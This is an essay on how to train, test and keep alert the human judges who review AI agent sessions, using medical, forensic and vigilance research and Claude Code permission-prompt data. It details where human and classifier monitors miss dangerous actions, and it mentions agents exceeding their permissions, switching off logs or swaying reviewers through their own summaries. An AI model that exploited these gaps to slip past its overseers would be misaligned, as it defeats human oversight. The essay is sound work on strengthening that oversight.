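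Kahneman and Klein would often give such a task to a formula. Their example is loan approval. Few borrowers default, so the available cues predict default poorly, and lenders who replaced loan officers' judgment with algorithms got faster and fairer decisions. They also cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts' judgments and mechanical predictions, mostly in medicine and psychology. The mechanical method did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Its main advantage was using weak cues consistently.

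Safety reviewers could borrow part of this approach by having judges answer specific questions, such as whether the customer had authorised a deletion, and combining their answers with a formula. But a formula needs many similar cases with known outcomes, and it goes out of date when conditions change. A developer with a new model usually lacks both such cases and stable conditions, so it still needs trained judges and has to give them the feedback that their daily work doesn't.

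### Why EEG experts disagree

Reading an electroencephalogram (EEG) is a good comparison because it also involves finding brief signs of trouble in a long, noisy record. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity as wavy lines. Between seizures, people with epilepsy may produce short, sharp waves called interictal epileptiform discharges, which help doctors diagnose the condition. But muscles, eye movements and normal sleep can produce similar waves.

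In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020) had eight specialists independently judge 13,262 candidate waves. On average, two specialists agreed on 72.4% of the waves, and they agreed on whether a recording contained any discharge for 80.9% of recordings. The collection included many doubtful waves because the researchers had told the people selecting candidates to include any they were unsure about.

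The specialists differed mainly in how much evidence they required. Jing and colleagues built a statistical model that scored each wave by its shape, then chose a separate cut-off for each specialist. This reproduced between 73% and 88% of each specialist's verdicts, and building a separate model for each person did no better. More lessons on the shape of discharges would therefore do little to remove the disagreement. Similarly, if two safety judges notice the same odd command but only one flags it, a shared criterion for flagging would help them more than further training in spotting odd commands.

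Written criteria did not noticeably improve experts' agreement or accuracy in Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025), *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*. Nine experts judged the same 200 recordings twice, at least 30 days apart. The second time, they also had to mark which of six standard criteria each wave met. They often disagreed about whether a criterion was met, so the checklist partly replaced one difficult judgment with six smaller ones. However, all nine already knew the criteria, and fewer than half watched any of the training videos, so the result is weak evidence about how well the criteria would help a beginner.

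The experts had two to thirty years of experience, and those with more were no more accurate. Nine experts are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result fits Kahneman and Klein's account. Usually only one person interprets each recording, and a definitive answer is hard to obtain, so a long career may provide very little feedback.

Improving the signal can help more than training the reader. *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* reports a test in which four epilepsy specialists read recordings from critically ill patients. They detected 41.2% of convincing discharges in the ordinary recordings, 60.3% after software had removed some of the interference, and 72.1% when a drug had paralyzed the patients' muscles. Agreement among the four also rose. A developer whose judges miss a deletion among 400 routine file reads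 might do better to hide the file reads than to train the judges further, though someone has to check that the filter doesn't hide deletions too.

Whole seizures last longer than single discharges and are often easier to recognise. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) found 97% agreement on seizures across 1,528 recordings. Such a figure can be high partly because most recordings contain no seizure and both readers correctly report none. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (2026) cites work on other large datasets in which agreement on seizures, corrected for chance, was only fair.

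### Listening for seizures

A signal that is hard to see may be easier to hear. *Detecting silent seizures by their sound* (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2018) used EEG signals to vary the pitch and loudness of an artificial voice. A normal recording sounds fairly smooth, while a seizure gives the voice a strong, loud rhythm. The team showed 34 medical students and 30 nurses a four-minute training video, then played them 15-second clips from 84 recordings. Seven of the recordings contained seizures, 25 contained seizure-like patterns, and 52 had neither. For comparison, neurologists with EEG training and a group of students looked at the same recordings on a screen.

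The results depend on whether the task is to find only seizures or also the seizure-like patterns:

| Group | Seizures only: hit rate | Seizures only: false-alarm rate | Both patterns: hit rate | Both patterns: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students listening | 98% | 34% | 79% | 15% |
| Nurses listening | 95% | 35% | 77% | 18% |
| Neurologists looking | 86% | 13% | 88% | 10% |
| Students looking | 76% | 35% | 62% | 35% |

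The study's summary reports the 98% hit rate for seizures together with the 15% false-alarm rate for the broader category, but no group achieved both on the same task. In the running example, a judge with the students' rates for seizures alone would find 98 of the 100 unsafe sessions but raise 3,366 false alarms a week. With their rates for the broader category, the judge would find 79 and raise 1,485 false alarms.

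Hearing nearly every seizure after four minutes of training is still impressive, but the listeners had several advantages. The pattern they had to detect was a rhythm, which people hear easily, and it lasted throughout the clip. They had one question to answer and didn't have to search hours of recording for the right 15 seconds. The scoring also favoured a high hit rate, because the researchers counted a recording as flagged if the listener heard a seizure on either side of the head.

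But there were only seven seizures. A method that detects two thirds of all seizures would detect all seven about 6% of the time. Adding more listeners doesn't solve this, since they all hear the same seven. The researchers also chose representative clips instead of testing patients as they arrived. The Hospitalist reported that Parvizi and a co-author invented the method and cofounded a company that licenses it.

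*Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, a 2025 review, describes a later bedside study of 34 intensive-care patients. Doctors without epilepsy training listened to 30 seconds from each side of the head. Their hit rate for seizures without visible convulsions rose from 0% on clinical suspicion alone to 100%, and their false-alarm rate fell from 24% to 15%. These results are encouraging, but a study of 34 patients can't include many seizures. The doctors also had trouble telling seizures from some similar patterns and from interference.

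Parvizi and colleagues didn't test their listeners before the training video, so their study can't show how much the training helped. In *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG*, Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues (2014) tested listeners before and after a short training session. They turned ten-second EEG recordings into notes on a musical scale and asked untrained listeners which contained seizures. The listeners initially did no better than chance, but improved significantly after the training. With that version of the sounds, people had to learn what a seizure sounded like before they could identify one.

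### Practice with immediate feedback

The best evidence on practice comes from a phone game described in *On-demand EEG education through competition* (Barfuss, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023). After a short tutorial and 25 practice questions, players judged waves from Jing and colleagues' collection one at a time, and the app immediately told them whether they were right. Small cash prizes encouraged them to continue. The researchers analysed the 901 players who answered at least 100 questions, most of whom did not read EEGs regularly.

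They described each player's progress with the formula

$$p(n) = a\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^b,$$

where $p(n)$ is the chance of answering question $n$ correctly. $N$ is 5,000, the number of questions at which the researchers assumed that learning levels off, $a$ is the player's accuracy at that point, and $b$ controls how quickly accuracy rises. On average, the fitted accuracy rose from 68% at the start to 81% after 1,000 questions. These figures imply a $b$ of about 0.025, so ten times as much practice multiplies accuracy by only about 1.06. Players gained nearly 7 percentage points in their first 50 questions, but only about 1 point between questions 500 and 1,000. The formula assumes that early practice helps most, so this division of the gains is only approximate.

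About 10% of the players reached 90%, the average final score of nine separate experts in a similar test. But the 32 epilepsy specialists in the game did no better than the players who weren't neurologists or epilepsy specialists, finishing at 78% compared with 81%. The answer key probably explains part of this. It counted a wave as a discharge if at least three of the eight original experts had said so, a cut-off that Barfuss and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Players could therefore improve by learning the key's cut-off, and a specialist with a stricter standard would lose points.

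This is useful if an organisation wants every judge to apply the same standard, but dangerous if the standard is wrong, because judges will quickly learn the mistake from the feedback. An answer key that checked only the final number in the fruit fly example would train judges to overlook the one-fly shortcut.

After 1,000 questions, players still flagged 18% of the waves that all eight experts had rejected. At that rate, a safety judge would raise 1,782 false alarms a week in the running example. Practice helped considerably, but it didn't make the average player good enough for work in which nearly every case is harmless.

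### Testing fingerprint examiners twice

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. The ridges provide detailed cues, but an examiner in a real case may never learn for certain who left the mark. For a test, researchers can collect marks from known fingers, so they know the true answer without relying on another examiner's opinion.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a retest of 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had compared about seven months before in an earlier study. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same source and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different sources. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", so few examiners switched to the opposite conclusion.

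EEG experts are about as consistent. In *Intra rater reliability in EEG interpretation by experts*, thirteen experts with an average of 19 years' experience agreed with their own earlier readings 90% of the time on whether a recording contained any epileptiform abnormality, and 82% of the time on other abnormalities.

A judge who gives inconsistent verdicts can't be fully accurate. Suppose a safety judge reads 100 sessions twice and changes ten verdicts from safe to unsafe or the reverse. One of the two verdicts on each of those ten sessions must be wrong, so at least ten of the 200 verdicts are wrong, and the judge's average accuracy over both readings can't be higher than 95%. This is true even if nobody knows which sessions were unsafe. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since someone who misunderstands the rules can make the same mistake every time.

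A retest like this is especially useful when a reference standard is expensive. The gap between tests has to be long enough for judges to forget the sessions. An "unsure" option would make the results more informative, because a judge who moves from "unsafe" to "unsure" has a different problem from one who moves to "safe".

### Feeling that one understands a model

People often feel that they understand a signal long before they can predict anything from it. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each one well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood the next candidate.

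Displays of a model's internals can easily produce the same feeling. An early example is feature visualisation, a method for studying neural networks that recognise images. Researchers generate a picture that makes one part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Someone sees something like fur or wheels in the picture and concludes that this part detects fur or wheels.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested whether artificial pictures that strongly activate one part of a network help people predict what else will activate it. Participants studied the pictures, then chose which of two new images would also activate that part. They were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If people either know the answer or guess, they knew it about 64% of the time. Participants did better with ordinary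 photographs that activated the same part, and answered faster and more confidently. The advantage held for both experts and non-experts.

The artificial pictures helped, but a simpler display helped more, and the researchers could learn this only by measuring predictions. Even a perfect score would show only that people could tell what activates one part of a network, whereas a safety judge needs to predict what the whole system will do.

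The newer text readouts need the same kind of test with people. Language models did much of the reading in the evaluations so far, and their scores don't show how much a person would learn from the same text.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but this can make people less careful. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents often treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies in the review found that people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These studies examined people's habits and trust, so they don't show how well a trained reader could use the reasoning to predict an agent's behaviour.

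A developer could measure this by stopping recorded sessions just before an important action and asking judges which of two actions the agent took next. One group sees only the transcript up to that point, a second also sees the real readouts or reasoning, and a third sees the transcript with readouts from a different session. All judges rate how well they understand the agent. If the third group feels as well informed as the second but predicts no better than the first, feeling informed is not evidence of actual understanding. Each group should answer several hundred questions, because someone who guesses on 100 questions will score between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time.

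### A training and qualification procedure

Training starts with a library of cases whose correct answers come from more reliable evidence than the display judges will use. The developer might investigate some real sessions in depth and stage others in which it knows what the agent did. It should set aside the test cases before training begins. Sessions from the same incident should all go into either the practice set or the test set, because otherwise judges can pass the test by remembering the incident.

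The developer also has to find out which cues good judges use, and the judges may not be able to say. The neonatal nurses initially couldn't explain how they recognised infections. Researchers asked them about specific babies, step by step, and identified the cues they used. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers checked the results with nurses at a second hospital, then turned the cues into a course for new nurses. A safety team could interview its best judges about specific sessions in the same way, but it should test the cues on new cases before teaching them, because a confident judge may also rely on cues that don't predict anything.

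Trainees then study worked cases, in which a teacher explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. *Teaching the 6 Criteria of the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology* (Nascimento and Beniczky, 2023) does this for EEG with a graphic that breaks the decision into six questions about a wave. For agent sessions, the most useful cases are probably similar pairs, such as the same folder deletion with and without the customer's permission. These pairs teach trainees to check for permission instead of reacting to the word "delete".

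Trainees next practice on cases, committing to a verdict on each before they see the answer. The feedback shows them the evidence that decided the case. About half the practice cases should be unsafe, because a trainee who sees one unsafe session in a hundred will learn very slowly. Trainees also need some practice with unsafe sessions at a realistic rate, or they may start to expect half of all sessions to be unsafe.

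Practising on 1,000 full transcripts takes more than 12 weeks of full-time work, so short excerpts are a sensible way to teach individual cues. But trainees also need to practise on full transcripts, because excerpts don't teach them to find the important page.

The qualifying test uses new cases and no feedback. Suppose the developer wants judges who find at least 90% of unsafe sessions, and the test includes 50 unsafe sessions. If the pass mark is 45 correct flags, a judge whose true hit rate is exactly 90% fails 38% of the time. With a pass mark of 42, that judge passes 94% of the time, but a judge with a true hit rate of only 75% also passes about 9% of the time. Using more cases reduces the risk of both failing good judges and passing weak ones. The test also needs plenty of safe sessions and a limit on false alarms, or a candidate could pass by flagging everything.

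Expertise is often narrow, so the developer should qualify judges separately for each kind of problem. Someone who reliably spots unauthorised payments may be no better than chance at recognising deception. A single overall score could hide this, especially if most of the test cases involve payments.

A judge's pass should expire when the developer changes the model, the summariser or the display. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, similarly recommends that organisations reassess how people rely on AI as systems evolve or grow. The retest should mix sessions from the old and new models. If a judge's score falls only on the new model's sessions, the old cues may no longer work or the new cases may be harder. If it falls on both, the judge's skill or criterion has probably changed.

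### How judges lose skill

A judge can also get worse while the model stays the same. Many safety judges will work with an AI system that highlights suspicious passages, and they may gradually lose the ability to find those passages themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

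The mechanism is plausible and follows from Kahneman and Klein's account, because a person who stops practising also stops getting feedback. The direct evidence on AI oversight is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who report difficulty staying engaged while supervising coding agents, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Neither measures whether reviewers become worse at finding unsafe actions.

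They also consider the objection that these effects are small and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is difficult, but it doesn't show that people lose skill by doing it. Showing that would require testing the same people over time.

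*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 observational study, run at several centres, of whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen as they work. Doctors who get used to these marks may search less effectively without them. Safety judges who rely on highlighted passages could develop the same problem. However, the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so changes in patients, staff or workload could also have affected how many growths they found.

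A developer can run a stronger test on its own judges. It first tests everyone without AI assistance, then gives a randomly chosen half the highlights for three months, and then tests everyone again without assistance on new cases. The other half are needed as a comparison group because the new cases may be harder. If scores fall more among the judges who used the highlights, the assistance has probably weakened their skill.

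Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, periodic retraining and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. They don't test how well these measures work or how much unassisted work is enough. If judges spent a tenth of their time working without AI, a team that works 5,000 hours a week would do 500 of them unassisted. The judges would still reach verdicts in those hours, but more slowly and possibly with more mistakes.

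Losing some ability to search may be acceptable if the judge mainly applies the customer's rules to passages that the AI has found, but it defeats the purpose if the developer employs the judge to catch what the AI misses. New judges are at particular risk because they may never learn to search a transcript if they always work with highlights. They should therefore pass the qualifying test without AI before they start using it, which also gives the developer an unaided score to compare with later ones.

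## Rare problems, long shifts and repeated approvals

A judge who passes a qualifying test can still miss many unsafe sessions at work. The test lasts a few hours and contains plenty of unsafe cases, while the job goes on for months and 99 of every 100 sessions are safe. Psychologists have found three reasons people miss things in jobs like this. Attention declines over a long shift, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they overlook things they aren't looking for. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

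### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrol sometimes missed signals that were visible on their screens. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force and published his results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. The pointer made a double step twelve times every half hour, and they had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

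A bored observer might miss more signals because they demand more evidence before reporting one, see less clearly, or stop watching for a few seconds. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last four minutes of a 20-minute task and found evidence of all three.

Reading transcripts should be easier than Mackworth's task in two ways. The reader sets the pace, and a deletion command stays on the page, whereas the clock hand's double step was over in a second. But a judge can read for a whole working day, four times as long as Mackworth's sessions, and can skim a page without realizing it.

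### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did, the base rate in the running example. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

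Experts also miss more problems in their normal work when those problems are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

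Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 showed that when targets are rare, people mainly change their criterion, meaning that they require more evidence before reporting a target. They could still tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people also stop searching sooner. Someone reading a transcript might therefore stop on page 15 when the decisive command is on page 40.

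A stricter criterion can be sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a judge should flag a session only if the evidence is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from an unsafe session as from a safe one, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

and $p$ is the base rate. If both mistakes cost the same, $\beta$ is 1 when half the sessions are unsafe and 99 when one in a hundred is. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, $\beta$ is 1 again even at a base rate of 1%. People seem to adjust to the base rate without being told to, and not enough to the cost of a miss.

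Extra judges may not help when problems are rare, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss a problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than one student, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give. With less extreme base rates, voting reduced the misses.

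### Overlooking the unexpected

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 didn't report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

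Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Neither tiredness nor a strict criterion explains it, since the radiologists weren't deciding whether to report a gorilla. A gorilla has no medical meaning, so the experiment may exaggerate how often radiologists overlook unexpected findings that matter. Still, a judge searching a transcript for unauthorised payments could easily miss a line in which the agent switches off the log.

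Specific questions have this drawback because judges search for what the questions cover. It probably helps to end with an open question, such as whether the agent did anything else the customer would object to, particularly if a second judge answers it without seeing the checklist.

### The same hit rate from different causes

Signal detection theory separates a judge's criterion from their sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell unsafe sessions from safe ones at any criterion. The usual measure of sensitivity is

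$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The judge in the running example has a $d'$ of about 2.9. The table shows three ways in which that judge's hit rate could fall to about 73%.

| What changes | Unsafe sessions found | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| The criterion becomes stricter, with the same $d'$ | 73 | 99 | 172 |
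| Attention lapses in a fifth of sessions, and the judge clears them all | 72 | 396 | 468 |
| The judge overlooks one type of problem, which makes up a fifth of the unsafe sessions | 73 | 495 | 568 |

If a judge's criterion for flagging has become stricter, the developer can recover most of the missed sessions by persuading the judge to flag on less evidence. This would do little for a judge whose attention lapses, because they didn't really read the sessions they missed. They need rest or fewer sessions. Neither flagging on less evidence nor a lighter workload helps a judge who overlooks a whole type of problem.

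### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time can face all three difficulties at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would make these decisions by default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, including the largest experiment so far on how people handle permission prompts.

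A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

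The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% for commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 commands, and testers blocked only six of those. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, detection would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

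The fall from 17% to 5% looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop examining requests after answering many of them. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The experiment also can't separate the effect of declining attention from that of rarity, since each additional safe prompt made danger seem less likely.

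There is good reason to expect people at work to do better than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also designed the comparison and had a product change to justify. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, finds the basic result convincing but points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

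The most important figure Anthropic did not publish is the false-alarm rate, or how often the testers rejected safe commands. They may have rejected almost none. But Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at that rate throughout, then by the end of a long session they were rejecting 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, which is close to rejecting commands at random.

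An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both rates for the classifier. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's internal traffic, which Anthropic treated as harmless, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. These figures come from an earlier version and different commands, so they can't be used to complete the comparison with the testers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on 128 harder tasks, which deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear. Automated review missed some of the actions that went too far.

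### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may do so because a plan is clumsy or solves the wrong problem rather than because it is dangerous.

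Frequent approval can also be a deliberate choice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening.

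In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to report approving actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, so warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them review actions closely.

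Two other sources give a better idea of how people perform when dangerous requests are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.

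| Source | Share of requests that were dangerous or unauthorised | Caught | Safe or required actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One request per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, 34 people approving every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev, game players | About 34% | About two thirds | 45% for one routine clean-up command |

The pattern fits the effect of rarity, but the commands, people and incentives all differed, and the game's players knew they were looking for threats. Many still approved threats that the game described on the screen. The command that players missed most often ran a script with a harmless name, and 64.7% of players approved it. They could see in the agent's history, just above the prompt, that the script sent data to an outside address.

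### Fewer and weightier decisions

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and allow everything inside it. This cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Another way is to ask people to approve a whole plan at once. People seem to read plans, but an agent can depart from a plan after someone approves it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked.

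Fewer prompts don't necessarily improve decisions. In a second version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the safe actions and left ten actions to the participant, including all seven unauthorised ones. This raised the unauthorised share of the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, no more than participants who reviewed every action.

In a third version, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unauthorised activity than those asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Eighteen actions are too few to tire most people, so the experiment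 shows that people can approve unauthorised actions without being tired, but not whether fewer prompts would help at the end of a long day.

Approvers also need to know what each request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. An approver can better judge a request that includes the effect, such as "permanently deletes 412 customer records". Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line list of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although this may be because more careful people do both.

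### Routing by stakes and reversibility

A developer can reserve human attention for actions that would do serious damage or that nobody can undo. Anthropic's system automatically allows file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

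The classifier has two stages, which use different criteria. A quick first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real excessive ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but increases misses to 17%. If people took over the second stage, they would see far fewer safe actions and a much higher share of dangerous ones. They could still add some misses by wrongly approving dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked.

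Suppose that in 6,000 of the 10,000 weekly sessions the agent only read files or made changes that the customer can easily undo, and that these include five of the 100 unsafe sessions. If the judges read only the other 4,000, they find about 86 unsafe sessions instead of 90 and raise 195 false alarms instead of 495. The work takes 50 people instead of 125. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the five unsafe sessions that nobody reads. A session in which the agent only read files can be unsafe if, for example, the files contained passwords, so the developer should still have someone check a random sample of the 6,000.

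*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should also show whether an action is recoverable. The idea is sensible but needs testing, because wrongly labeling an action as recoverable could make people careless about approving it.

### Breaks and workload limits

Mackworth found that his observers kept up their early performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Telling them whether they had detected each double step also reduced the decline. This is good evidence for the clock task, but it doesn't show that half an hour is the right limit for reading transcripts. A developer could find a suitable limit by placing unsafe test sessions at random points in the day and comparing hit rates after one, two and four hours of reading.

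Judges could use breaks from reading to discuss difficult cases or write up incidents. But if they read for only half of each day, the 10,000 sessions will require 250 people instead of 125. Managers who want the breaks but don't want to hire more people may expect everyone to read faster.

The number of approval decisions a reviewer makes may matter more than the hours they work. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did much worse after 50 prompts, and a busy agent can produce that many in an afternoon. A limit on consecutive approvals, followed by a change of task or reviewer, would be easy to test.

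### Seeded cases

Airport X-ray machines can add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and then tell the screener that it was a test. With these seeded cases, screeners see threats more often and get feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Seeded cases can also measure a judge's hit rate, but their effect on the judge's criterion, meaning how much evidence the judge needs before reporting a threat, is useful on its own.

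In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback improved people's criterion. The improvement lasted while targets were rare and people received no feedback. Several other attempts to correct the criterion failed.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images. For everyone, 20% of the cells in the ordinary images were cancerous. The platform also mixed in test images that came with feedback, and either 20% or 50% of these were cancerous. People who received the 50% test images missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary ones. Part of the improvement came from a looser criterion for calling a cell cancerous, so the developer has to plan for more false alarms. A base rate of 20% is also far higher than 1%, and the effect may be different when nearly every case is safe.

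If a session judge reads 80 transcripts a week, adding eight unsafe test sessions would raise the unsafe share to 10% and add four hours of reading. Raising the share to 50% would take about 78 test sessions and nearly double the work. The test sessions also need to vary, because if every one involves a deletion, judges will get better at finding deletions and may pay less attention to everything else.

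### Signs of trouble in the logs

Review software can record when a judge opened each session, how far they scrolled, how long they took and what they decided. If judges' attention lapses, some decisions should be too quick for the length of the transcript, especially late in the day. A stricter criterion for flagging should lower the flag rate at all hours, as in the table above, where total flags fall from 585 to 172. If rarity also makes judges stop searching sooner, they will spend less time on the sessions they clear.

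Inattentional blindness leaves almost no trace. It barely changes the flag rate, and a judge may spend plenty of time on the right page and still miss the problem, just as 12 radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. The best way to detect it is to run test sessions with problems the judges haven't seen before.

Activity and confidence are poor signs that a judge is paying attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded the eye movements, heart signals and mouse clicks of 36 people who worked with a coding agent. Participants readily recognised faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often ran generic checks and felt highly confident while missing defects that set off no warning.

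The same patterns in the logs can have harmless causes. Judges get faster with practice, and they flag fewer sessions if a new model behaves better. Randomly assigning sessions to judges helps separate these explanations, because a safer model should lower everyone's flag rate, while one judge's fatigue lowers only their own. Individual judges are still hard to assess because each flags so few sessions. Someone who reads 80 sessions a week should flag between four and five on average, but will flag one or none in about 5% of weeks by chance. In a team of 125, about six people will flag that few in a given week even if everyone is fully alert.

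## Keeping the judgement independent of the AI

Even a rested, well-trained and alert judge can give a verdict that reflects an AI's judgement instead of their own. The agent under review may persuade the judge through its summary, its comments in the log or its answers to questions. The developer may also give the judge an *assistant*, a second AI system that highlights passages, suggests verdicts or criticises the agent's work, and the judge may repeat the assistant's mistakes.

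Judges should check an agent's account of its own conduct against something the agent didn't write. Advice from an AI assistant needs different treatment, because the assistant may be right more often than the judge. Ignoring the advice would waste good help, but it is hard to use it without simply copying it.

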